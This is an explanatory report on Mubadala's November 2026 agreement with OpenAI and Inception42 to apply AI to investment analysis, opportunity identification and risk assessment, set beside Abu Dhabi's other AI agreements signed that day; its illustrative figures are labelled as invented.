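# Mubadala's November 2026 agreement with OpenAI on AI for investment analysis

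## Mubadala, OpenAI and Inception42: who the parties are

On 2 November 2026 Mubadala Investment Company, an investor owned by the Government of Abu Dhabi, signed an agreement with OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, and Inception42, an Abu Dhabi company that installs AI systems for large organisations. The agreement covers using AI to analyse investments, find opportunities and assess risk. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* carries the official text from WAM, the state news agency of the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

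Abu Dhabi is the largest of the UAE's seven emirates and holds most of the country's oil. Its government invests through several institutions with similar names and overlapping leadership, so a report about "Abu Dhabi's" money in AI may concern any of them. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Mubadala as the emirate's sovereign investor and Inception42 as a subsidiary of G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group. Crown Prince Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then watched the signing of the Mubadala agreement and three others that day.

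### Mubadala

Sovereign investors invest on behalf of a state. Some hold foreign shares and bonds as savings for later generations, while others buy and build companies, partly to develop the economy at home. Mubadala does a lot of both.

The Government of Abu Dhabi owns all of Mubadala, and the ruler appoints its board by decree. A January 2017 law created the present company and placed two older state investors, Mubadala Development Company and International Petroleum Investment Company, under it. Mubadala's *Santiago Principles Self-Assessment* (2022), which compares its governance with a voluntary code for sovereign funds, describes its mandate as earning sustainable, risk-adjusted financial returns in support of a diversified and globally integrated economy. "Risk-adjusted" means that a 10 per cent return from a safe asset counts for more than the same return from a gamble. Mubadala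 funds its investments from operating cash flow, borrowing and asset sales, and it pays dividends to the government.

Mubadala reported in its annual results that it managed AED 1.4 trillion ($385 billion) at the end of 2025, 17 per cent more than a year earlier. During the year it invested $39 billion and took $38 billion out of investments. It intends to keep investing about $39 billion a year (Rahman, 2026, *Mubadala to maintain annual investment of $39bn with Asia in focus*). Global SWF, which tracks state investors, counted $26.2 billion of Mubadala investments in the first nine months of 2026, more than for any other sovereign fund (Aletihad, 2026, *26.2 مليار دولار صفقات استحواذ «مبادلة» في التسعة أشهر الأولى من 2026*).

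Mubadala reports a yearly return of 10.7 per cent for the five years to the end of 2025, and 10.3 per cent for the ten. Money that earned the ten-year rate would have grown to about 2.7 times its starting amount. Both figures are internal rates of return, meaning the constant yearly rate at which the money paid in would have grown into the money received plus the value of what the investor still holds. That remaining value is an estimate for assets such as private companies and power plants, which have no daily market price. The Abu Dhabi Media Office notes that Mubadala has published only these multi-year rates since 2021, and no annual revenue or net income. Outsiders will therefore wait a long time to see any effect of AI in the results, because 2027 will be one year in a window of five, and Mubadala will have bought most of the assets in that window before it signed with OpenAI.

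The portfolio also affects what an AI system would have to read. Private investments made up 42 per cent of it, public markets 20 per cent, and real estate and infrastructure 17 per cent, according to Khaleej Times' *Mubadala assets hit $385b as UAE sovereign funds boost global clout* (2026). Unlike listed companies, which publish their accounts, private companies share theirs with prospective buyers in confidence, so much of Mubadala's analysis must rely on documents that are never published online.

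The same newspaper put 44 per cent of the portfolio in the United States and nearly a quarter in the UAE. Al Bayan's *الصناديق السيادية.. قوة وطنية تصنع ازدهاراً عالمياً* (2026), a December survey of Emirati funds, puts the foreign share much higher, at over 90 per cent. But its own regional breakdown adds up to only 76 per cent abroad, which fits the earlier account better.

### Abu Dhabi's other state investors

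The Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs, a government body, oversees three principal sovereign funds: the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA), Mubadala and L'imad. It also oversees the national oil company, ADNOC, which signed its own agreement with OpenAI on the same day as Mubadala. This division of the funds is recent. Aletihad's *Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs issues resolution* (2026) records the council's decision, announced on 30 January, to put the assets of ADQ, another state holding company, under L'imad. ADQ's holdings included Etihad Airways and the Abu Dhabi stock exchange, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi rolls $263B sovereign wealth fund ADQ into new investment vehicle* (2026). Asia Asset Management's *Abu Dhabi’s newly minted wealth fund L’imad* (2026) reported that ADQ would cease to exist after the takeover. Khaleej Times still described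 ADQ as a separate investor in April, but Al Bayan's list in December included L'imad and not ADQ.

The leadership of Abu Dhabi's state investors overlaps. Sheikh Khaled, who watched the OpenAI signings, chairs L'imad, which is not a party to the Mubadala agreement. The deputy ruler, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, chaired both ADIA and the technology investor MGX at the start of 2026. In June he led the Investment Affairs Council's review of the first-quarter performance of Abu Dhabi's largest sovereign funds, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi reviews performance of sovereign wealth funds amid global economic shifts* (2026).

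MGX, which invests in AI and other advanced technology, is the company easiest to mistake for Mubadala, because Mubadala founded it with G42 and it owns shares in OpenAI. Mubadala committed more capital to MGX in 2025, and MGX has since raised $49 billion through an AI fund, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*.

The Abu Dhabi Investment Council (ADIC) has nearly the same name as ADIA but has belonged to Mubadala since 2018. It invests through outside fund managers, who choose the companies. In 2022 it worked separately from Mubadala's own investment teams, although the two had the same board. The November announcement mentions only Mubadala, so it is unclear whether ADIC will use the new tools. ADIC would need them for a different kind of analysis, since choosing a fund manager means judging a person's record and method more than a company's accounts.

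| Institution | What it does | Size | Place in the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mubadala | Invests directly and through funds, at home and abroad | $385 billion at the end of 2025, as Mubadala reported | Signed it |
| ADIC | Invests through outside fund managers | Invested $19 billion in 2025 | Part of Mubadala; the announcement does not mention it |
| ADIA | Holds a global portfolio across more than two dozen asset classes | Publishes no figure; Semafor put it at $1 trillion, Al Bayan at $1.2 trillion | None |
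| L'imad | Builds national companies and invests abroad | $300 billion, as Al Bayan estimates | None |
| ADQ | Held state companies until L'imad took it over | $263 billion in January 2026 | None |
| MGX | Invests in AI and advanced technology | Aims for more than $100 billion, as Zawya reports | None; a shareholder in OpenAI |

Mubadala Capital, the group's asset-management business, manages, advises on or administers over $430 billion. That is more than Mubadala's whole portfolio because most of it belongs to clients.

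### What OpenAI sells to large organisations

OpenAI develops the GPT series of language models. A language model is a program trained on very large quantities of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to summarise documents, answer questions about them and write computer code. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as search, files and spreadsheets. In investment work, a language model can summarise a company's annual report, while an agent could collect five years of reports, copy the figures into a spreadsheet, search for any missing year and draft a memo.

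Large organisations can buy access to the models and build their own software around them, or buy a more complete product. OpenAI's product of the second kind is Frontier, which MEED's *Adnoc signs major AI agreement with OpenAI and G42* (2026) describes as a platform for connecting and coordinating AI agents across a company's operations. ADNOC will use Frontier under a multi-year deal (Stanciuc, 2026, *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents*). The announcement of Mubadala's agreement does not name the product Mubadala will use. Mubadala also has its own AI platform for investment work, MAIA.

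OpenAI also lets its UAE customers choose in-country inference, which runs on specialised chips (GPUs) in data centres inside the UAE. Inference means running a trained model to produce an answer, and the user's question and any attached files must be sent to the machines that do it. A state investor that holds confidential papers from sellers has an obvious interest in where those papers go. The official text mentions in-country inference for ADNOC and the Abu Dhabi Government, but not for Mubadala.

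### G42 and Inception42

G42 is a group of technology companies. Core42 provides computing infrastructure, Presight leads the group's work on AI for energy, and Inception42 builds AI applications and installs them for governments and companies.

Inception42 began in 2017 as a research centre, the Inception Institute of Artificial Intelligence, and became known for Jais, an Arabic language model released in August 2023. Middle East AI News' *First commercial product from G42's Inception announced* describes the company's later move into business products, starting with procurement software. The company shortened its name to "Inception" and used that name for several years.

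Inception began changing its name to Inception42 in June 2026, starting with its website, social media and email, according to Campaign Middle East's *G42's Inception rebrands to Inception42*. Alan Griffin, the company's head of marketing, said there that the firm had outgrown a brand that dated from its research days. Earlier sources use the old name, including the Department of Government Enablement (2026), an Abu Dhabi government body, in February, and Channel Post MEA's *Solutions+ and Inception to Scale Enterprise AI Implementation across the GCC*, on a May partnership with Solutions+, a Mubadala company. There was no merger, and Ashish Koshy was chief executive before and after the change, so older accounts of Inception's products describe the same company that signed with Mubadala.

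One of those products, (In)Alpha, is directly relevant to the agreement. G42's *Inception* page lists it as a platform for institutional investors that searches large volumes of unstructured data, meaning text and other material not organised in tables. G42 promises faster decisions, less bias and higher returns, but offers no measurements in support. The company has also built investment management platforms with Abu Dhabi organisations, which Channel Post MEA's *Inception Redefines Enterprise Efficiency with AI-Powered Innovation* does not name. In a July 2026 interview with Zaman (2026), *Inception42, Microsoft partner to scale agentic AI from pilots to UAE operations*, Koshy named investment and energy as the company's two main specialisms. Inception42 was therefore already selling software for investors when it signed with Mubadala. The announcement does not specify whether Mubadala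 will receive (In)Alpha, a version of it on OpenAI's models, or something new.

Inception42's likely job is easier to infer. A general language model has no access to a client's files, approval rules or past decisions until someone connects it to them. After an interview with Koshy, نوفل (2026) reported in *الرئيس التنفيذي لـ«إنسبشن 42»* that Inception42 links OpenAI's models to ADNOC's data and operations under their deal with the oil company. Koshy described that deal as part of a wider five-year partnership with OpenAI and mentioned the cooperation on investment alongside it. A similar division of labour would be natural at Mubadala, with OpenAI supplying the models and Inception42 fitting them to the investor's systems.

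### From a first idea to a finished investment

Bain & Company (2025), a consultancy that helps sell (In)Alpha, divides an investor's work into sourcing and screening, due diligence, support for the investment committee, and monitoring after the deal. To give a sense of scale, Mubadala paid $600 million in 2025 for a minority stake in Nord Anglia Education, which runs international schools in 37 countries. The price is real, but the forecasts below are invented for illustration.

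Sourcing is the search for possible investments. Banks and other investors suggest some, and an investor's own staff find others by following an industry. Screening then eliminates most of them after a quick look at size, price and fit. The announcement's phrase "opportunity identification" covers this stage. Mistakes here are hard to detect because rejecting a good company doesn't show up as a loss in anyone's accounts.

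The next step is investment analysis in the narrow sense, in which staff forecast the company's income, costs and cash, and estimate what the stake might be worth in a few years. For $600 million to earn 10.7 per cent a year over five years without dividends, the stake must sell for just under $1 billion. If it sells for $800 million, the return falls to about 5.9 per cent. Spreadsheets have long handled this simple arithmetic, but it is hard to judge whether enrolment, fees and the mood of future buyers will support the higher price.

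Due diligence means checking the company's accounts, contracts and prospects before the investor pays. Lawyers and accountants read leases, loan agreements and tax records for anything that would undermine the forecast. Risk assessment combines their findings with wider risks, such as a change in interest rates or in a country's rules on foreign owners. People in the industry often use "investment analysis" loosely to mean all the work up to this point.

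The proposal then goes to the investment committee, which approves or rejects it. Under the procedure Mubadala described in 2022, its investment teams found and recommended investments, and the relevant committee had to approve each one before the purchase. The main committee, made up of the managing director and ten other senior executives, approved or endorsed all major investments. An AI system that serves the teams can therefore influence a decision without making it, by affecting which companies the committee sees and what the papers contain.

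For years after the purchase, the team compares the company's results with the forecast and works with its management, while a valuation committee periodically decides what the holding is worth. Risk assessment also continues across the whole portfolio, since thirty sound investments can still share one weakness. Decisions to sell major holdings go back to the investment committee.

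## What the announcement says about the Mubadala agreement

The official statement of 2 November covers the Mubadala agreement in one 33-word sentence. The English version, which Gulf News published, says the three signatories will "apply advanced AI capabilities to investment analysis, opportunity identification and risk assessment". The stated purpose is "more informed investment decisions and long-term value creation".

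The November agreement is about using AI to choose and check investments of any kind. "Financial analysis" would be a looser description, because that term includes work the statement doesn't mention, such as preparing a company's own budget, and normally leaves out the search for new investments, which the statement does include. The statement also doesn't concern putting money into AI companies. *Mubadala ties up with US firm Together AI for UAE investment opportunities* (Khan, 2026) reported an arrangement of that sort, made in September, under which Mubadala and the San Francisco company are looking for investments in the UAE's AI industry and infrastructure.

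The only quotation in the statement is from Sam Altman of OpenAI, who praised the UAE's adoption of AI in general terms and did not mention Mubadala or investment. The statement includes no remarks from Mubadala, G42 or Inception42.

### The English and Arabic versions

Al Bayan published the Arabic statement on the same day. It covers the same agreements in the same order, but its sentence on Mubadala does not match word for word.

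| Part of the sentence | English | Arabic, translated literally |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | An agreement "to apply" | An agreement that "aims to employ" |
| Technology | "advanced AI capabilities" | "AI" |
| First use | "investment analysis" | "analysing investments" |
| Second use | "opportunity identification" | "spotting opportunities" |
| Third use | "risk assessment" | "spotting risks" |
| Effect on decisions | "more informed" | greater "efficiency" |
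| Wider result | "long-term value creation" | "sustainable economic value" |

The missing "advanced" probably means little. The Arabic paragraph on ADNOC includes the word, so an Arabic equivalent was available, but it is hard to see why Mubadala would sign with OpenAI for anything less than its advanced models.

The Arabic also differs on risk, using a single noun, *rasd*, for both opportunities and risks. The word means watching for something or detecting it. An analyst can spot a risk by reading in a contract that a company's largest customer is free to leave next year. Assessing that risk also requires estimating how likely the customer is to leave and what the loss would cost. If the chance is 10 per cent and the cost $200 million, the expected loss is $20 million, which an investor can take off the price it offers. A tool that only spots risks would leave those estimates to Mubadala's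 staff.

The two versions also suggest different tests of success. A better-informed decision rests on more or better evidence and may take longer, while a more efficient one takes less time or fewer people but may be no better than before. Mubadala could measure the hours saved within months, but it would need years of returns to learn whether its choices had improved. The contrast is weaker in Arabic, though, because the word for efficiency, *kafa'a*, can also mean competence.

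This wording is weak evidence of what is in the contract, because Abu Dhabi institutions describe their AI agreements in similar phrases whatever the work. In February, the Abu Dhabi Fund for Development, which finances projects in other countries, signed an agreement with Inception42, which then had a different name. ADFD (2026) listed greater efficiency, decisions based on data, faster analysis and more accurate monitoring among the aims. The three parties and the broad areas of work are the safest details to take from the November statement, since both versions agree on them.

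### What the three uses normally involve

The statement contains no examples of the three uses. The explanation below is an interpretation based on how investors ordinarily work, and Mubadala may have something narrower or broader in mind. Any figures without a source are invented.

Investment analysis starts with reading. Suppose a team is considering a company that runs private schools, with yearly revenue of $400 million, rent of $100 million and other costs of $220 million. Its accounts show a profit of $80 million. If revenue and all costs grow by 3 per cent a year, profit will be about $93 million after five years. But the leases, which are separate documents, might raise the rent by 5 per cent a year, which would reduce that profit to $81 million.

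The team puts such facts into a valuation model, usually a spreadsheet that turns a forecast into a price. If buyers of school companies pay 12 times yearly profit, the business would sell for about $1.11 billion on the first forecast and $970 million on the second, a difference of $140 million caused by one clause in the leases. An AI system could help by finding the clause, building the spreadsheet, or noticing that the spreadsheet doesn't match the leases. "Investment analysis" could mean any of these separate abilities.

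Inception42's earlier work points to one likely component. In October 2025 it signed a memorandum with Kensho, the AI unit of the financial data company S&P Global, on AI for investment platforms. The plans included joint research and "data retrieval agents" (Inception, 2025). Such an agent would take a request like "list the debts of these five school operators" and return the figures from a database. This would be useful but modest help, since an analyst would still have to decide what the debts mean for the price.

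Opportunity identification can be a filter or a search. As a filter, an AI system would compare a long list of companies with the investor's mandate, its rules on which industries, countries and investment sizes to consider. A spreadsheet can already sort companies by size and country, but a language model could add criteria expressed in words, such as "earns most of its income from long contracts".

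Even an accurate filter leaves a lot of reading when good candidates are rare. If 20 out of 2,000 companies would suit the investor, a filter that catches 90 per cent of the suitable ones and wrongly passes 5 per cent of the rest would produce a list of 117 companies, only 18 of them (about 15 per cent) suitable. Staff would have far fewer companies to study, but they would not see the two suitable ones that the filter dropped. Stricter settings would shorten the list but drop more suitable companies.

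The task is more ambitious if it is treated as a search. The World Economic Forum's *How AI can redefine investment strategy and generate value for financial firms* (2025) describes AI that finds hidden market trends and flags new industries or undervalued assets "long before competitors take notice". It also predicts that AI will take several years to reach its full potential in investing. Calling an asset undervalued implies that other buyers have misjudged it, which is a much bolder claim than saying that a company fits a mandate. The advantage of spotting such assets early would also shrink if other buyers asked similar models the same question.

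Either way, Mubadala would have to tell the system what counts as a good investment. The Arabic text's phrase "sustainable economic value" could include benefits to the UAE's economy as well as Mubadala's own returns, and Mubadala's mandate covers both. A system that ranked investments by return alone would rate a factory in Abu Dhabi the same as a foreign office block with the same expected return, even though only the factory would create jobs in the UAE.

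Much of the work of assessing a single company's risk consists of changing one assumption at a time in the valuation model. This is important when the company has debt, because a fall in its value causes a larger percentage loss for its owners. If a company is worth $1 billion and owes $600 million, its owners' share is worth $400 million. A 10 per cent fall in the company's value reduces that share to $300 million, a 25 per cent loss.

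Investors run stress tests on a portfolio to estimate the loss from a particular shock. Mubadala's published figures are enough for a crude one. It has 44 per cent of its $385 billion portfolio, or about $169 billion, in the United States. If those assets lost a fifth of their value, Mubadala would lose about $34 billion, which is close to 9 per cent of the portfolio and nearly as much as it invests in a year.

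The multiplication needs no AI, but estimating exposure is harder, because a label such as "United States" describes how the accounts classify a company better than how exposed it is to the shock. A European manufacturer that sells mainly to Americans would also suffer, while an American company that sells mainly to Asia might not. Language models could help find such links by reading the reports and contracts of hundreds of holdings, which few risk teams have time to do. Someone would still have to choose which shocks to test, and might miss the most damaging one.

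The statement does not mention several other parts of an investor's work, including valuing existing holdings, timing sales and trading shares on a market. The announcement uses "value creation" to describe a hoped-for result of the agreement, not a task for the AI, although private investors often use the phrase for improving a company after they have bought it.

### Who would make the decisions

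Both versions present AI as support for investment decisions. Neither suggests that AI will approve investments. Under the procedure Mubadala described in 2022, its committees hold that power.

This still leaves a wide range of possible arrangements. At one end, an analyst asks a model to summarise a report and then reads the report anyway. At the other, a model finds the company, writes the forecast and drafts the recommendation, and the committee sees little independent human work. A spokesman could truthfully describe both as support for more informed decisions. In practice, they differ in how much of the underlying material a person reads before the vote, which the statement does not cover.

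### What the announcement leaves out

The sentence lacks most of the terms that an outsider would need in order to judge the agreement:

- There is no price, and no indication of who pays whom. Mubadala might pay OpenAI according to how much text its models process and Inception42 for its engineers' time, or it might pay one of them for everything.
- The statement gives no start date, length or deadline for a first working system. It presents the agreement as signed, not as a tool already in use.
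- No model or product appears in the sentence. The contract could specify one, or it could give Mubadala whatever OpenAI releases next, in which case someone would have to test the system again after each change.
- "Mubadala" might mean only the parent company's investment teams, or it might also include the Abu Dhabi Investment Council and Mubadala Capital.
- Nor is it clear which data the AI may read. Confidentiality agreements with sellers usually limit who else may see their documents, and a software supplier could count as an outsider.
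- The statement is silent on where the models will process Mubadala's data, and on whether OpenAI or Inception42 may keep any of it or use it to improve their products.
- It does not divide the work between OpenAI and Inception42. A fourth company may even be involved, since Solutions+ (2026), Mubadala's own consultancy, agreed in May to help install Inception42's AI across the group.
- Nobody has the stated job of checking the output, keeping a record of it or answering for an error.

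Some of these gaps are ordinary, since companies often keep the price of a software contract private and an investor has good reason not to disclose which documents its systems can read. The missing mention of checking is more noticeable, because the same statement promises that Abu Dhabi officials will oversee decisions on permits. Mubadala may have such checks, but confirming that requires other evidence.

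### Statements since the signing

Press coverage on the day of the signing gave no further terms. *Altman signs four Abu Dhabi deals, from permits to Mubadala investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited the Abu Dhabi Media Office, the emirate's press service, and repeated the three uses in plainer words.

In his interview with نوفل the next day, Inception42's chief executive, Ashish Koshy, mentioned the cooperation on investment and then said that the company and OpenAI would bring in more industries "step by step" over the five years of their wider partnership. His remark makes it plausible that the work for Mubadala will run for a similar period, but doesn't establish it. He may have meant only that investment was one of the first industries on their list.

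At the end of November, the original announcement was still the only headline about the agreement on the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Mubadala* page, which collects official news about the investor. Five other items were listed above it, including a tennis tournament, a sailing final and the programme for Abu Dhabi Finance Week. A list of headlines is a limited guide, since an executive could mention a new detail in a speech or interview that the press service files under another title.

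## The other three agreements and how the Mubadala agreement compares

Abu Dhabi announced the Mubadala agreement on the opening day of ADIPEC, its annual energy conference, which ran from Monday 2 November to Thursday 5 November. The agreement has no special connection with energy. Rahman (2026) reported in *Energy security, AI and supply deals take centre stage* that the Iran war and the growing use of AI in oil and gas dominated the discussions. The organisers expected 239,000 visitors, according to IT Business Net's *What Abu Dhabi Heard When Sam Altman Said One Word About Energy* (2026).

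Sam Altman and Sultan Al Jaber, who runs ADNOC, spoke at the opening of the conference, according to the organiser's press release, dmg events' *HE Dr Sultan Al Jaber and Sam Altman highlight energy* (2026). Mina Al-Oraibi, editor-in-chief of The National, interviewed Altman at the ceremony. He told her there was "no room for debate" about people keeping control of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Must Retain Control as OpenAI Expands UAE AI Deals* (2026).

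ADNOC very probably signed its agreement there too. EconoTimes' *ADNOC Signs OpenAI Frontier Deal With G42, Gulf News Reports* (2026) placed the signing at ADIPEC, and IT Business Net described an opening ceremony with a keynote, a signing, and then Altman's speech and interview.

It is less clear where Mubadala signed. The official text says Crown Prince Sheikh Khaled watched all four signings, which suggests a single ceremony, but it doesn't mention ADIPEC. EconoTimes reported that Abu Dhabi announced all four agreements at the conference, while a caption in The National's *Why Abu Dhabi's AI deals have global implications* (2026) says only that they were announced the same week. The parties may have signed everything in the conference hall, or signed elsewhere and repeated the ADNOC signing on stage. Either way, Altman's remark about human control was general and shouldn't be treated as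 a term of the Mubadala agreement.

### ADNOC: planning oil fields

ADNOC's multi-year agreement with OpenAI and G42 has the most public detail. G42 is taking part through Inception42. ADNOC will use Frontier, the platform for AI agents that OpenAI launched in February. The companies have not disclosed the price or when the system will start work.

This kind of platform lets agents pass work to one another. One agent might estimate how much oil a new well would produce, another might forecast the price of that oil, and a third might check whether a refinery has room for it. Without the platform, an employee would have to copy each answer into the next tool and check whether the answers were based on different start dates.

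The first application will be planning how to develop oil and gas fields, which involves deciding where to drill, in what order, and which pipelines and plants to build. Stanciuc reported that ADNOC believes the system could produce a complete plan in hours instead of months. This forecast doesn't cover whether the faster plans will be as good.

ADNOC also wants the agents to consider prices and profit margins before it extracts any oil. Suppose it can produce 100,000 barrels a day from either of two reservoirs, and oil from the second costs $2 a barrel more to produce but sells for $3 more. The second would earn an extra $1 a barrel, or $36.5 million a year, but engineers who looked only at cost would choose the first. The planned tools would look for such effects across production, refining, transport, sales and trading, according to B.T.'s *Arabisk olieselskab indgår aftale med OpenAI*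 (2026), which drew on ADNOC's press release.

The ADNOC agreement is partly about investment. A field plan commits large sums years before the oil earns anything, and the official text includes investment among the decisions the system will connect. ADNOC's post on X, quoted in webindia123's *ADNOC signs landmark partnership with OpenAI and G42* (2026), refers to "operational, capital and commercial decisions" and says ADNOC's experts will keep oversight of the consequential ones.

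This makes ADNOC the closest available example of what OpenAI and Inception42 might do at Mubadala, but ADNOC's data are very different from Mubadala's. ADNOC can give the system decades of records on fields it already operates, whereas Mubadala's teams often have to rely on a seller's confidential papers to judge companies they have never owned.

An earlier ADNOC system, ENERGYai, was also designed to include OpenAI models, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology. The AI company AIQ developed it with ADNOC, G42 and Microsoft, and ADNOC expected a first working version in mid-2025 for tasks such as interpreting seismic surveys. The official claim that ADNOC is the first energy company to deploy OpenAI's "frontier technology" therefore makes most sense as a claim about the Frontier platform. B.T. reported that ADNOC intends the new platform to complement ENERGYai. Mubadala could likewise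 add OpenAI's tools to MAIA, its own AI platform, without replacing it.

The ADNOC agreement also includes staff training and cybersecurity work under an OpenAI programme called Daybreak Blue.

### The Abu Dhabi Government: checking applications against rules

The Abu Dhabi Government and OpenAI are working on the Machine-Readable Government initiative. It turns a defined set of policies and regulations into a form that AI systems can apply to help officials with routine checks on permits and certificates. The Department of Government Enablement leads the work. The Abu Dhabi Agriculture and Food Safety Authority is already using a first pilot, on food imports.

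Suppose a rule required chilled meat to have a health certificate issued no more than 30 days before it arrives. Staff would first break the rule into conditions: the product is chilled meat, it has a certificate, and the certificate was issued no more than 30 days before arrival. The AI system would then find the dates in the importer's papers. If a vet signed the certificate on 1 October and the ship arrived on 5 November, the gap would be 35 days, so the system would report a failure and link it to the rule. An official would make the final decision. Ordinary software can calculate the gap, so a language model helps mainly by finding the dates in papers that every exporter lays out differently.

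Accounts differ slightly on how much the AI does. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi & OpenAI Launch Machine-Readable Government Initiative* (2026) describes it as returning "decisions linked to exact clauses", while the official text calls the results assessments and reserves final decisions for officials. The difference could become small in practice. Essaid (2026) reported in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* that the deal would reduce processing from days to minutes. Officials could still review each application as carefully as before if most of those days were spent in a queue, but they will read much less if they used that time for reading.

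A senior official also told Essaid that the partnership began early in 2026, months before the signing. Announcement dates are therefore a poor guide to when work began. Mubadala may also have been trying out OpenAI's models before November, although nothing in the announcement indicates this.

The initiative is part of a larger programme. In *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services*, Rashid (2026) described a plan for a government that would anticipate residents' needs and handle routine tasks automatically, and named trust and privacy as the main challenge.

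Permits are in one way easier for AI than investments, because an inspector can check an assessment against the rulebook the same day, while no rule can settle what a school company will be worth in five years. An AI system at Mubadala could still link each figure in a proposal to a page of the seller's accounts. This would help the investment committee check the facts but would do little to test the forecast.

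### Inception42: a five-year partnership

The agreement between Inception42 and OpenAI is the only one without a customer. For five years, the two companies will encourage the use of OpenAI's models in government, business and education in the UAE. They will also build systems together for large organisations. OpenAI will supply its models and engineers, and Inception42 will supply consultants and its experience of applying AI.

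Unlock Blockchain reported an earlier, similar partnership between G42 and OpenAI, under which G42 would build products on OpenAI's models for financial services, energy, healthcare and public services. The two are also partners in a UAE data-centre project, which OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes as the first Stargate site outside the United States. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that in February 2026 they were developing a version of ChatGPT for the UAE government, adapted to the local language, political outlook and limits on speech.

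The announcement doesn't describe the partnership as exclusive, and OpenAI and Inception42 both work with other partners in the UAE. OpenAI signed an agreement with the Abu Dhabi Government without Inception42. Inception42 works with Microsoft on controlling AI agents that run on several companies' platforms, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft and G42's Inception42 Join Forces on Enterprise Agentic AI*.

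### The four agreements side by side

The table combines the official text with what ADNOC and the press have added.

| | ADNOC | Abu Dhabi Government | Mubadala | Inception42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | ADNOC, G42 (through Inception42), OpenAI | Abu Dhabi Government, OpenAI | Mubadala, Inception42, OpenAI | Inception42, OpenAI |
| Length | "Multi-year" | Not stated | Not stated | Five years |
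| OpenAI platform | Frontier | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| In-country inference | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Human oversight | Yes, of consequential decisions | Yes, officials make final decisions | Not stated | Not stated |
| Already running | Start date not disclosed | Yes, a pilot on food imports | Not stated | Not stated |

Inception42 has a part in three of the four agreements. The Mubadala agreement is the least specific about terms, as it is the only one for which every row after the signatories is blank. The five-year agreement is almost as unspecific about terms, and its purpose, "adoption of frontier AI", is much vaguer than the three tasks named in the Mubadala sentence.

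These blanks are weak evidence that Mubadala's contract lacks the missing terms. The official text on ADNOC also omits the multi-year length, the Frontier platform's name and the oversight by experts. Those details came from ADNOC's own statements and the press. If ADNOC had stayed quiet, its column would look much more like Mubadala's. ADNOC had an obvious reason to give details, since its industry was meeting in the city that week. Mubadala's contract may well contain a fixed term and rules on human review that nobody publicised.

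In-country inference is a partial exception because both mentions of it are in the official text itself. Its absence from the Mubadala sentence is therefore a little more informative. Mubadala might not have decided where to run the models, or it might be willing to use data centres abroad. The writer may also have left it out to keep the sentence short.

### What in-country inference protects

With in-country inference, an analyst can ask a model about a contract without the contract having to leave the UAE, and the machines aren't on foreign territory, where another government could seize them. An organisation whose rules forbid sending certain papers abroad may have no other way to use the model.

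Abu Dhabi's government has asked for similar arrangements from Microsoft, another American supplier. The government's licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, keep all AI processing within the UAE, according to the Department of Government Enablement (2026). Mubadala belongs to the same government, so it could probably get OpenAI to run its models in the UAE if it asked.

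The protection is narrower than the name may suggest, because inference is separate from storage. A supplier could compute an answer in Abu Dhabi and keep a copy of the conversation in another country, unless the contract forbids it. For the Abu Dhabi Government, the official text specifies that "real-time model computation" will run in the UAE but doesn't mention where OpenAI will store records.

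Engineers with permission can log in to a machine from abroad, so its location does not determine who can read the data on it. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, also lets US authorities use legal orders to demand data that American communications and computing providers control, even when the data are in another country. If the law applies to OpenAI's service, US authorities could demand Mubadala's files even if they were stored in a UAE data centre.

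G42, a local operator, will provide the computing infrastructure for ADNOC's system. A similar arrangement at Mubadala could be awkward if Mubadala were considering buying a G42 competitor, since the competitor's confidential accounts would pass through G42's machines. Encryption and strict access rules can reduce this risk, but Mubadala would have to write them into the contract.

AI agents create another gap because they use outside tools. If an agent running in Abu Dhabi searches the web for a private school company's debts, the search terms may go to a foreign search engine, whose operator could then learn that someone in Abu Dhabi is interested in the company. For an investor trying to buy quietly, that interest may be more sensitive than anything in the files.

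A service that can run only in one country stops when that country's data centres stop. This is a practical concern in the UAE, given how prominent the Iran war was at ADIPEC. In-country inference also does not improve the analysis, since a model that misreads a lease elsewhere will also misread it in Abu Dhabi.

### Is the five-year agreement the route to Mubadala?

The Mubadala agreement may stand alone, or it may be one project within the five-year partnership between Inception42 and OpenAI. The second seems more likely, but none of the parties has confirmed it.

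ADNOC's deal is the best evidence that Mubadala's agreement falls under the five-year partnership. Inception42's chief executive, Ashish Koshy, told نوفل that ADNOC's deal is part of the partnership, and Mubadala's has the same structure, in which an Abu Dhabi institution signs with the same two suppliers. Mubadala is also clearly one of the "large UAE organisations" for which the partners intend to build systems. ADNOC signed its own agreement even though the partnership covered the work, so Mubadala may have done the same.

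The official text contains some evidence for the other side. It introduces the five-year agreement with "In addition", after the Mubadala sentence, and names government, enterprise and education as the agreement's areas. Investment could fall under enterprise, but neither the text nor Koshy explicitly made that connection.

The government agreement is a further reason for caution, because it shows that an existing relationship with Inception42 doesn't ensure that OpenAI's work will go through that company. The Department of Government Enablement has been a partner of Inception42 since February, when they agreed to start with software for procurement and staff management, according to the department's announcement. OpenAI still signed the Machine-Readable Government agreement without Inception42. In Mubadala's case, the evidence is stronger only because Inception42 signed the agreement.

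Even if the inference is correct, it reveals few of the missing terms. The five-year agreement would probably govern how OpenAI and Inception42 share their work, while the Mubadala agreement would set the tasks and the access to data. A five-year partnership between suppliers can include a six-month project for a customer. Mubadala also would not necessarily get Frontier or in-country inference just because ADNOC does.

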